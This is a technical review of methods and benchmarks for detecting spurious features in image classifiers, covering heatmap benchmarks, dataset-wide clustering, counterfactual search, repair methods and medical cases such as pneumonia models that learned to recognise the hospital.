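The difference between the two match columns matters more than either column alone. When the model used the tag, the match was 0.21 higher for Integrated Gradients on the hand X-rays and 0.01 higher for SmoothGrad on the knees, but 0.05 lower (0.71 against 0.76) for the input gradient on the dogs. By these scores, a heatmap that seems to highlight a tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it.

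Guided backpropagation had the best match in every set and usually the most false alarms. This fits its results in the randomisation test, because a tag has sharp edges and a method that mostly traces edges will highlight it in any network.

However, SSIM may exaggerate the false alarms. It usually compares two images window by window and averages the results. If the tag covers 4% of the picture, a black heatmap would miss the tag but still score about 0.96, because it matches the ideal map almost everywhere else. A normal model could therefore score high just because its heatmap is mostly dark.

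Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a related weakness when they applied the same measures to invented heatmaps. Heatmaps of random noise scored 0.965 for their match with the true feature, compared with 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two images of random noise score below 0.00023. Both figures can be correct, because SSIM contains constants that depend on the assumed range of pixel values, and maps that vary little within that range score as similar to one another. If this explains the difference, the boundary between "weak" and "high" similarity depends on how the maps are scaled.

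### Why the blur was harder

With the blurred background, the match fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 for all methods and all three sets of pictures, even though the researchers knew exactly where the blur was. This is partly because a blur has no outline and covers a large area. A heatmap that marks scattered points in the background may have them in the right place and still look nothing like a map of the whole background. A viewer who noticed those points would also have to work out that the sharpness of the background mattered, not its contents.

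The exact size of the drop is uncertain. For the blurred hand X-rays, the main comparison gives matches of 0.13 to 0.21, but a second table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Does the conclusion about unknown features follow?

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps don't reveal a spurious feature to a user who is unaware of it. They based this partly on clean-image similarity, which covers the case where the user has only pictures without the tag. If the spurious model's heatmaps look like the normal model's on these pictures, the heatmaps won't alert the user to the feature.

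But the maps did not look alike. For every method except guided backpropagation, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is in or just above the range that the researchers' rule of thumb counts as weak. By their reading of the measure, three of the four methods should have alerted a user. For the blur, the similarity was even lower, between 0.22 and 0.38.

The conclusion may still be right, because a low similarity score doesn't establish that a person would notice a fault. The score requires a second, normal model, and a developer who had one would not need the heatmaps. It also lacks a baseline, because two normal networks that start from different random weights may produce different heatmaps, and none of the four measures shows how different. The choice of pictures also matters, as Yona and Greenfeld showed for the randomisation test. Even a large difference between heatmaps doesn't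 show which model is faulty or suggest that the fault involves a tag.

The invented wolf network from the earlier sections shows how little a clean picture may offer. On a photograph of a husky on bare ground, its heatmap for "wolf" is

$$\begin{bmatrix}3 & 4\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

and it would be exactly the same if the network gave snow a weight of 0 instead of 2. The heatmap can't highlight snow that isn't in the picture. In a real network, learning to use a tag may also change how the network treats the bones, so the heatmaps of clean X-rays can differ. But to benefit from this, a radiologist would need to know what a sound network's heatmap looks like.

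Cardozo and colleagues measured how much information such heatmaps contain. For each of three planted features, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple drawings of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to judge from a single heatmap whether it came from a spurious network. They used heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind for training and from the other 30 of each kind for testing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

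| Planted feature | Planted class, feature present | Planted class, clean picture | Other classes, clean picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 90.2% | 83.7% | 59.0% |
| Vertical stripe | 95.8% | 90.1% | 68.9% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 87.2% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

So even clean pictures can reveal a planted feature, provided they come from the class that had it. But this classifier had learned from the heatmaps of 140 networks with known faults, all trained for the same task, and a developer with a single suspect model doesn't have such a collection. Cardozo and colleagues think that people often can't see this information and that new tools should extract it. A later section describes an experiment with 200 participants, from the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, that gives more direct evidence of what people notice.

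### Concepts and training pictures

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation on the same models. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as a tag. TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate the network's internal features for these pictures from its features for other pictures. This gives a direction in the feature space that represents "tag". TCAV then measures how much the logit of a class changes when the features move in that direction.

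When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the spurious models relied on them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, since it showed no reliance on the planted features in normal models. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as the finger joints, the wrist and the forearm bones, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. The test may have missed a real difference, but TCAV only scores the concepts a user chooses, so it can't give a score for a tag that the user doesn't think to test.

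A variant called ACE tries to find concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The second alternative ranks the training pictures by their *influence*, an estimate of how much the model's error on a test picture would change if a training picture counted for more. To make this feasible, the researchers computed it on a simpler copy of each network. For a tagged hand X-ray, the most influential training pictures of a spurious model were more often tagged too. This is a useful clue for someone who chooses a tagged X-ray and looks for tags.

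One common measure of quality counts how many of the top training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. It improved when the model relied on the spurious feature, probably because a tagged "pre-puberty" X-ray brings up other tagged X-rays, which are all "pre-puberty" too. A developer who relied on this measure would have more confidence in the broken model.

### Making sure that the model needs the feature

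Adding a tag doesn't remove the other evidence from a picture. A network that responds to the tag may also use the bones, so a heatmap that highlights both could be accurate and still score lower when compared with an ideal map that marks only the tag. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem on an earlier set of dog and bird pictures, where each animal had its own kind of background. A network trained on these pictures could reach high accuracy from the background alone or from the animal alone, so a correct heatmap wouldn't necessarily ignore the animal.

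To solve this, they took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels by coin flip, and planted a feature in all pictures with one of the labels. The bird then gives no information about the label, so a network with high accuracy must be using the planted feature. The features were a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy, and the researchers examined the heatmaps of those.

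A correct heatmap should place nearly all its importance inside the altered region. None of the five methods (input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best. On average, it placed 69% of the importance inside regions that covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random map. As the networks' accuracy rose during training, they must have relied more on the planted feature, but only SHAP's maps of watermarks clearly showed this increase. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a drawback, because people need the most help with features they can't easily see.

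A network that has learned "watermark means positive" can answer "negative" because the watermark is absent, and a correct heatmap would then highlight an empty corner. Their design also showed that the methods often did worse at this than at highlighting a watermark that was there, a fault that a search for visible tags would miss. A heatmap of a negative answer may therefore mislead the user about why the network gave that answer.

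### Tags, lines and patches

Other benchmarks support the idea that the feature's shape matters. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) used a network that diagnosed an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training pictures. They scored each heatmap by the share of the planted feature's pixels that fell within the heatmap's top 10% of pixels. They scored only pictures where adding the feature changed the diagnosis, so the model's reliance on it was certain in each case.

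SHAP did extremely well on the tags but poorly on the lines. Sun and colleagues explain that SHAP works with segments of the picture, and one segment can cover a small tag completely. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training pictures had contained the feature. This score is calculated only from the feature's own pixels, so a heatmap can't score well just by being dark elsewhere. That makes it stronger evidence of false alarms than SSIM. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found that some methods are more likely than others to overstate a feature's importance.

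Attri-Net, a model that first draws a map for each disease and then computes its diagnosis from the maps, had the best balance in the X-ray test. *Attri-Net* (2024) reports a later test in which the top 10% of the map for an enlarged heart contained 74.7% of the tag's pixels. Training the model to avoid the tag reduced this to 0.2%. A useful explanation should change in this way, but the model has to be built to use these maps from the start, so the method doesn't help someone who has to check an existing network.

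In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) pasted small patches, such as a smiley emoji, into one in 3,000 ImageNet training images and changed those images' labels. Adding the emoji to test pictures then made the trained network classify 95.8% of them as "bullfrog". The researchers applied 16 attribution methods to pictures containing a patch and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the patch's location.

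Casper and colleagues also ran an edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion beat it consistently in both networks tested. The input gradient, LIME and a few others beat it on average, but only modestly. Each patch covered about 8% of the picture, a size that suits occlusion well. They warn that occlusion handles very small features, very large features and combinations of features poorly.

They also question whether heatmaps are needed here. A developer who has pictures with the emoji can see that the network classifies them as bullfrogs. If nobody has such pictures, a heatmap won't reveal the fault. They therefore favour methods that generate new patterns to trigger a class, which can in principle reveal a patch the developer has never seen. They tested seven existing methods of this kind, which did more with less information but still left much room for improvement.

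### When the model combines several features

These tests mostly measure whether a heatmap can find one region. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) also trained networks to follow rules that involve several regions. Their pictures can contain a letter, a large box and a small box, placed randomly on a black background. Under a simple rule, the answer depends only on whether the large box is present. Under more complex rules, it depends on both boxes, or on the letter unless a certain box appears. They could generate any combination of these objects, so they could check that each network had learned its rule.

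A heatmap counted as successful if more than half of its total importance fell on the objects that mattered. Under simple rules, most methods managed this on average, although the input gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Under complex rules, every method did worse, and only one succeeded for all combinations of objects. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its heatmaps.

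The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant objects even under simple rules, and they got worse as pictures contained more objects. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst scores were far below the halfway mark. They regard the scores on simple pictures as a rough upper limit on performance in practice. *AttributionLab* (2023) similarly justifies fully synthetic tests as a laboratory check before anyone applies a method to a real model.

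The benchmarks don't agree on a best method:

| Benchmark | What the score rewards | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Resemblance to an ideal map of the tag | Guided backpropagation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Importance inside the altered region | SHAP |
| Sun and colleagues | The feature's pixels among the top 10% | SHAP, among methods for existing networks |
| Casper and colleagues | Correlation with the patch's location | Occlusion |
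| Kim and colleagues, simple rules | Importance on the relevant objects | A version of DeepLIFT, which also uses a baseline |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different methods. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, did not test SHAP or occlusion. But guided backpropagation came first in one benchmark and among the worst in two others, which suggests that how a benchmark scores explanations matters as much as which method it tests. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before examining a real model, developers train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and try the planned explanation on it.

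### Transformers and vision-language models

These benchmarks used convolutional networks, which build their feature maps from small neighbouring areas. Many current models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks of both kinds. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers. For instance, on transformers in which every patch can attend to every other, Grad-CAM and its relatives were much less stable under small changes to the picture.

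That study used real photographs without planted features, so it can't show whether a transformer's heatmap would point to a planted tag. Among the earlier benchmarks that Nishankar and colleagues list, only FunnyBirds, which uses artificial pictures of birds, tests a transformer on synthetic images. They also found that Grad-CAM-type methods scored high on a common test that checks whether a heatmap's peak lies within a box around the object. Those high scores mostly disappeared when they compared the maps with the object's exact outline.

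*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that, for vision-language models such as CLIP, explanations based on hiding parts of a picture are often unstable and depend on whether the hidden parts are replaced with black patches, noise or blur. A developer who wants to know whether CLIP relies on a hospital tag would therefore have to repeat the planting experiment on CLIP, hiding the tag in more than one way.

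## How are spurious features found across a whole dataset?

A heatmap that highlights a tag suggests that the model may be relying on the tag, but only for one picture. Most pictures of the same class may have no tag, so a developer who checks a few dozen heatmaps could easily miss the problem. To search a whole dataset, researchers sort thousands of pictures into a few groups that a person can look through. They then test any suspected feature separately, for instance with real photographs that show the feature without the object.

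### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, sorts pictures by their heatmaps. It comes from the same 2019 work as the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag. On a tagged photograph, a faithful "horse" heatmap for such a classifier is bright in the corner with the tag, and on an untagged photograph it has to be bright somewhere else. SpRAy separates these heatmaps in four steps, as Delzer and Bender describe:

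1. Compute a heatmap $h_i$ for every picture with layer-wise relevance propagation, and usually shrink it.
2. Calculate how similar each heatmap is to its nearest neighbours, with $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. Identical heatmaps score 1, and all other pairs count as 0.
3. Put these similarities in a matrix $S$ and compute $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give every heatmap a few coordinates, and heatmaps with many strong links end up close together.
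4. Cluster these coordinates, or plot them and look for clusters by eye.

A person then looks at the pictures in each cluster. One horse picture with a bright corner in its heatmap might be an accident, but a whole cluster of them shows that the network regularly uses that corner to recognise horses. In Delzer and Bender's example with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps for "zero" formed two clusters, one where the network used colour and one where it used shape.

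In the invented wolf network, the "wolf" map has the values 3, 4, 2 and 2 for an animal in snow, and 3, 4, 0 and 0 for the same animal on bare ground. With $\sigma = 1$, their similarity is only 0.018, so they would probably end up in different clusters. But if the animal in the snow faces the other way, the first two values swap places, and the similarity to the original map falls to 0.37 although the network does the same thing in both pictures. Because the formula compares maps position by position, a tag that always sits in the same corner is easy to cluster. Clustering relevance scores from a deeper layer can help separate features that overlap in the picture, such as background texture and a colour cast.

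#### A test with known spurious features

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five image datasets, each with one known spurious feature. For four of them, they drew samples of 1,000 images in two versions. In one version, the feature matched the class in 98% of the images, which left ten exceptions per class. In the other, only one class had such a small group of exceptions. In the fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, a follicle's size naturally correlated with its stage of growth.

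One study used SpRAy to divide each of two classes into pictures with and without a spurious feature, then counted how many pictures in each of the four groups had been sorted correctly.

| Task | Spurious feature | Accuracy in the worst group | Accuracy in the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 81.8% | 100% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 20.0% | 99.4% |
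| Healthy tissue or cancer | Colour cast from the hospital | 64.5% | 99.8% |
| Stage of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 63.4% | 96.5% |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable groups | No usable groups |

For the watermark and the colour cast, Delzer and Bender got a complete set of groups for only one of the two versions. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a strong watermark, but only six (20%) belonged there. They had expected better because the 2019 work had used a watermark as its example. But their watermark appeared in every picture and varied only in strength, and ten exceptions may be too few to form a recognisable pattern.

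Some clusters formed around features that nobody had planned. In the tissue images, SpRAy picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class. The blond and non-blond faces tended to group by background colour, which suggests that the background correlated with hair colour in that sample. These might have been useful discoveries in a real search, but here there were no labels to check them against.

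Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand on plots, after trying many layers and settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature could have got the same results. Some heatmaps that people could easily read clustered badly, while less clear ones for the squares clustered very well.

### Splitting a class score into components

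Neuhaus and colleagues group pictures by what raises the class score. For a class $k$, the list $\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$ records how much each internal feature adds to the logit. In their network this list has 2,048 entries, too many to inspect for each of 1,000 classes. They therefore apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the lists for all training pictures of the class. If $\bar\psi_k$ is the average list and $v_l$ is direction number $l$, the contribution of that component to the logit is

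$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\,\big[\psi_{kj}(x)-\bar\psi_{kj}\big]\Big)$$

Here $j$ runs over the internal features. The second factor measures how far the picture lies from the class average in direction $v_l$, and the first converts that distance into logit units. All the components together, plus a constant $c_k$, give back the logit exactly:

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

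Suppose one in ten of the wolf pictures used to train the invented network shows snow, and the pictures are otherwise alike. Snow in the bottom half of a picture adds 1 to the "wolf" score, so it adds 0.1 on average. The only component is snow, with a value of 0.9 for a picture with snow and −0.1 for a picture without it. But if every wolf stood in the same amount of snow, the whole contribution would be part of the constant, and snow would not appear as a component. The method suits features that appear in some pictures of a class, such as the feeder in 15% of the hummingbird pictures.

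For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues take the 128 components that vary most and generate an image for each. They start from plain grey and change the pixels, within a fixed limit, to make $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ as large as possible. With an ordinary network this would produce meaningless noise, so they use a robust one. They keep the ten components whose images get the highest probability for the class. A person then sees each component's generated image, the five training pictures with the highest values of $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, and Grad-CAM heatmaps of what raises that value. The person marks the component as spurious if

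- the generated image mainly shows something other than the object,
- the five training pictures all show that same thing, and
- the heatmaps are bright mostly outside the object.

The generated image is the strictest of these conditions because the search starts from a grey picture, which contains nothing that suggests a hummingbird. If the search produces a feeder without a bird and the network classifies the image as "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder is probably a harmful spurious feature, meaning one that can trigger the class on its own.

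Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A machine learning researcher marked 337 components, and a second person reviewed these, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

An earlier search, Salient ImageNet, had reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes. It examined the five individual internal features with the largest average contribution to each class, and five people voted on whether the heatmap for each feature lay off the object. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the higher count partly to this looser standard, which admits harmless spurious features. They also found that the top five features often responded to similar pictures, and that none of the five for "hummingbird" revealed the feeder. When they applied their own method to Salient ImageNet's network with the looser standard, they found more spurious features than Salient ImageNet had.

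### Confirmation with real photographs

To confirm their findings, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. For selected classes, they went through the top 625 photographs that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a photograph only if it did not show the object and three ordinary ImageNet classifiers gave the same wrong answer. This left between 77 ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car") photographs per class. OpenImages has few photographs of feeders, so many of the "hummingbird" photographs showed red flowers, and the researchers also searched Flickr for feeders. The photographs contain nothing artificial that could have confused the classifiers, as covering part of a picture might.

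Spurious ImageNet is a test set of such photographs, with 75 for each of 100 spurious features. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature and not the object. The scoring compares a randomly chosen ImageNet test picture of a class with a randomly chosen photograph of its spurious feature alone. A classifier's score is the chance that it gives the class a higher probability for the first picture, averaged over the 100 classes, so a perfect score is 1.

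| Classifier | Training pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.921 |

All of these classifiers share the robust network's spurious features to some degree, which suggests that the training pictures cause them. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection that has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A model trained to recognize bird feeders should be less likely to label one a hummingbird, and models trained on ImageNet-21k did score better. But the classes "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected, and models trained on billions of web pictures did no better than those trained on ImageNet-21k.

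Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers had got it wrong. The collection therefore consists of difficult cases, and the scores don't measure how often an ordinary photograph of a feeder would fool a classifier. This selection rule also puts those four classifiers, including the robust ResNet-50, at a disadvantage against the others.

### Pictures on which two models disagree

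When no collection contains the right photographs, a generator can make them. Augustin and colleagues use DiG-IN, their method for counterfactual images, to search for pictures on which two classifiers $f$ and $g$ disagree as much as possible about a class $y$. They start with Stable Diffusion's picture for "a photograph of" the class and adjust the generator's inputs to increase

$$p_f(y\mid x) - p_g(y\mid x)$$

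Researchers compared CLIP, which matches pictures to class names, with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The search produced waffles that CLIP labeled "waffle iron", an ordinary spoon on a wooden table that it labeled "wooden spoon", and pictures of outer space with the words "space bar", which it labeled as the keyboard key. CLIP seems to respond to the individual words in a class name. The researchers then retrieved similar real pictures from the web collection LAION-5B, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them.

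A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. When a ConvNeXt was compared with a vision transformer, the search produced images of empty wine glasses that one model classified as "goblet" and the other as "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both answers as errors because the images show no ImageNet object. The search would also miss errors that both models make, such as classifying an empty feeder as "hummingbird". This is a serious gap because the classifiers in the Spurious ImageNet test shared so many faults.

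### Fewer features to describe

Simplifying the model can also make the search manageable. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) starts with a ResNet-50 that uses 2,048 internal features for every ImageNet class. The paper keeps these features but fits new weights for the final layer, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Each class then depends on only 20 to 30 features, and accuracy falls from 74.0% to 72.2%.

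Inspecting only the largest weights of the original layer would not have worked as well. The original network's accuracy was 58.5% using only the ten strongest features per class, and still 55.2% using only the others. The sparse version's accuracy was 69.8% with its top ten features per class and 10.8% without them.

Wong and colleagues then asked crowd workers to describe the features. For each feature, workers saw the names of two classes and pictures from both that activated it strongly. A second, unrelated class narrows down the possible patterns, since pictures of ballplayers alone may share grass, caps and a fence. The workers said whether the pictures shared a pattern, described it in their own words, and marked it for each class as part of the object or part of its surroundings. They identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse network than for the original one.

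To check these descriptions, Wong and colleagues edited pictures by hand. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse network predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". The original network's prediction changed in only some of these cases. The method's weakness is that the sparse network is a different model, so its faults may not all apply to the one in use. The researchers also measured this with text and found that a fault carried over to the original model in a weaker form. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments made a sparse classifier label 74.4% of them harmless, compared with 62.2% for the original.

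### Automated discovery since 2025

Recent methods use other models for more of this work. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) produces a written report on a classifier without using any of its training pictures. A language model fills in the blanks in a prompt, Stable Diffusion generates pictures from it, and the method adjusts the words until the pictures score highly for a class. GPT-4o mini then describes 50 such pictures and summarises the descriptions in a report on possible biases. Finding the words takes about ten minutes per class. *DEXTER* examined the five strongest features for "dog sled" in a robust network, and none corresponded to a sled.

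One test of the reports used a classifier with a planted bias. It had learned to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties on pictures with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. Volunteers rated the reports on this classifier 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5, and those on an unbiased classifier 3.89 and 3.88. However, the volunteers already knew about the biases, so the ratings don't show that the reports would help anyone discover them.

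Better evidence comes from using DEXTER's words to fix a model. Carnemolla and colleagues used them to pick out groups of pictures in a dataset of celebrity faces, then retrained a blond-hair classifier with more emphasis on the groups it got wrong. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 91.3%, about the same as retraining with correct group labels (90.0%). They also added the main cue from each report to the prompt used to generate new pictures, and the classifier's score for the class rose. This makes it less likely that the language model invented the cues, but changing the prompt can also change other things in the picture.

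Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for spurious features in the connections inside vision transformers. They train a second network to imitate part of the transformer's computation with a small number of active features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as wheels or a blue surface. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

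$$\hat w_{s\to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active})\cdot w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ comes directly from the second network's weights. To find shortcuts, they compare the strength of a connection with how often its two features occur together.

They checked the connections by replacing each class's ten most strongly connected features with their average values. Over 50 ImageNet classes, this lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while replacing random features did not lower it. Accuracy fell less for two other transformers, from 70% to 44% and from 76% to 62%. The connections therefore affect the model's answers, but the test does not show whether the features are relevant, like wheels, or spurious, like snow. Chen, Li and Peng describe their search as the first that needs no knowledge of the subject. A statistic of the network can flag an unusual connection, but whether that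 connection is a fault depends on the task.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, examine image search, where there are no correct answers to compare with. They take a set of pictures of one kind, such as faces, and have a model like CLIP rank them for a query. Another model writes captions for all the pictures, and a language model extracts the things mentioned in them. For each thing $e$, the method compares its share among the top-ranked pictures with its share in the whole set:

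$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

In a set of portraits, a search for "good" returned too many smiling faces. A search for "person" with the AIMv2 model favoured Asian women by 18.7 percentage points and Asian men by 16.9.

Errors in the captions can shrink the difference between the top-ranked pictures and the rest without reversing it. If the captioner mentions a smile in 60% of the pictures that have one and in 10% of those that don't, a true difference of 20 percentage points shows up as $(0.6-0.1)\times 20 = 10$ points. This assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rates in both groups, which may not hold if the captioner and the search model learned similar associations.

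Parent and colleagues repeated the "person" search on a second set of portraits, and 14 of 15 associations kept the same sign, but some became much weaker. The preference for pictures with a shirt, for example, fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. An association can also have an indirect cause, such as smiling people tending to be closer to the camera. For the "good" search, they also removed the direction for "smiling" from the model's representation, and the share of smiling faces then returned to normal.

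All of these methods still need human judgement. SPELUNKA reports everything that is over-represented, and someone has to decide which of it is a problem. DEXTER has a language model make this decision first, but the model may label a pattern a bias because it sounds like one.

### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a model really relies on a feature, removing that reliance should improve its answers on pictures where the feature is misleading. Neuhaus and colleagues do this with SpuFix, which needs no retraining. It subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logit, with $[a]_+$ standing for $a$ if $a$ is positive and for 0 otherwise:

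$$\text{new logit} = f_k(x) - \sum_{\text{spurious } l}\big[\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)\big]_+$$

In the invented network with one snowy wolf in ten, this lowers the "wolf" score of the husky in snow by 0.9, from 2.75 to 1.85, so the network now answers "husky", which scores 1.875. If half of the wolves had stood in snow, the component would be only 0.5 and the answer would still be "wolf". SpuFix removes only what a feature adds beyond the class average, so it works best when the feature is rare in the class.

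SpuFix raised the robust network's score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763. Part of this gain was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the test photographs for their high values of $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, the quantity that SpuFix subtracts. The results for other classifiers are more independent. For these, SpuFix finds the direction in the classifier's features that best follows $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ across the training pictures. All the scores improved or stayed the same, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gains were small. VOLO-D5 rose from 0.882 to 0.907, and BEiT-L rose from 0.921 to 0.927.

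Other repairs retrain the model. Delzer and Bender compared five of them on the same datasets they had used for SpRAy. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation*, or CFKD, changes a training picture until the classifier changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the class has changed too. Suppose a classifier answers "husky" once the snow behind a wolf turns to grass. The teacher says the animal is still a wolf, so CFKD adds the picture to the training set with the label "wolf", because the set lacked pictures of wolves on grass.

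The table compares CFKD with two other repair methods. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with many errors, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to the spurious feature. Both methods had correct labels showing which pictures contained the feature. The figures are accuracies averaged over the four groups.

| Task | Before repair | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
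| Square, ten exceptions per class | 51.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, ten exceptions per class | 51.3% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond, ten exceptions per class | 72.7% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue, ten exceptions per class | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tissue, one small group | 75.4% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets. Bender helped to develop both CFKD and the method that makes its counterfactuals, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful. The teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced pictures, which a developer with a biased dataset would not have. A human expert in its place would have to judge 4,000 counterfactuals, four for each of 1,000 pictures.

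An attempt to correct a model can fail even when the spurious feature has been identified correctly. In the second tissue dataset, Delzer and Bender had themselves created the correlation with the colour cast, yet CFKD brought no improvement, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Some of the counterfactuals they inspected changed the cells and others changed mainly the colour, but without training in pathology they could not tell what had gone wrong.

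## What have visual explanations exposed in medical models?

The difficulty that Delzer and Bender had in judging tissue images is common in medicine. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but it takes some knowledge of radiology to know that doctors don't look for COVID-19 at the edge of the diaphragm. Researchers who audit medical models have therefore combined visual explanations with expert knowledge and tests on images from other hospitals.

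### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital alone was a strong predictor of the diagnosis.

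Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH combined, a rule that ignored the X-ray and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two. Recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the X-rays come from one hospital, and the network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It scored only 0.815 on Indiana's.

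To find out which image features reveal the hospital, the researchers trained another network to predict where each X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps had 49 cells, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Because most of the image helped identify the hospital, no single feature stood out until the researchers subtracted the scores for the other two hospitals, as in a contrastive heatmap. The maps then highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side.

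These heatmaps explain the network that identifies hospitals, not the one that detects pneumonia. They show only that hospital-specific markers were available to use, although Delzer and Bender describe the case as a pneumonia model that based its predictions on them. The evidence that pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue comes from a different experiment, in which Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

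| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The experiment also doesn't identify which features the pneumonia networks used. They may have used the token, but differences in image processing or compression could also have let them tell the hospitals apart.

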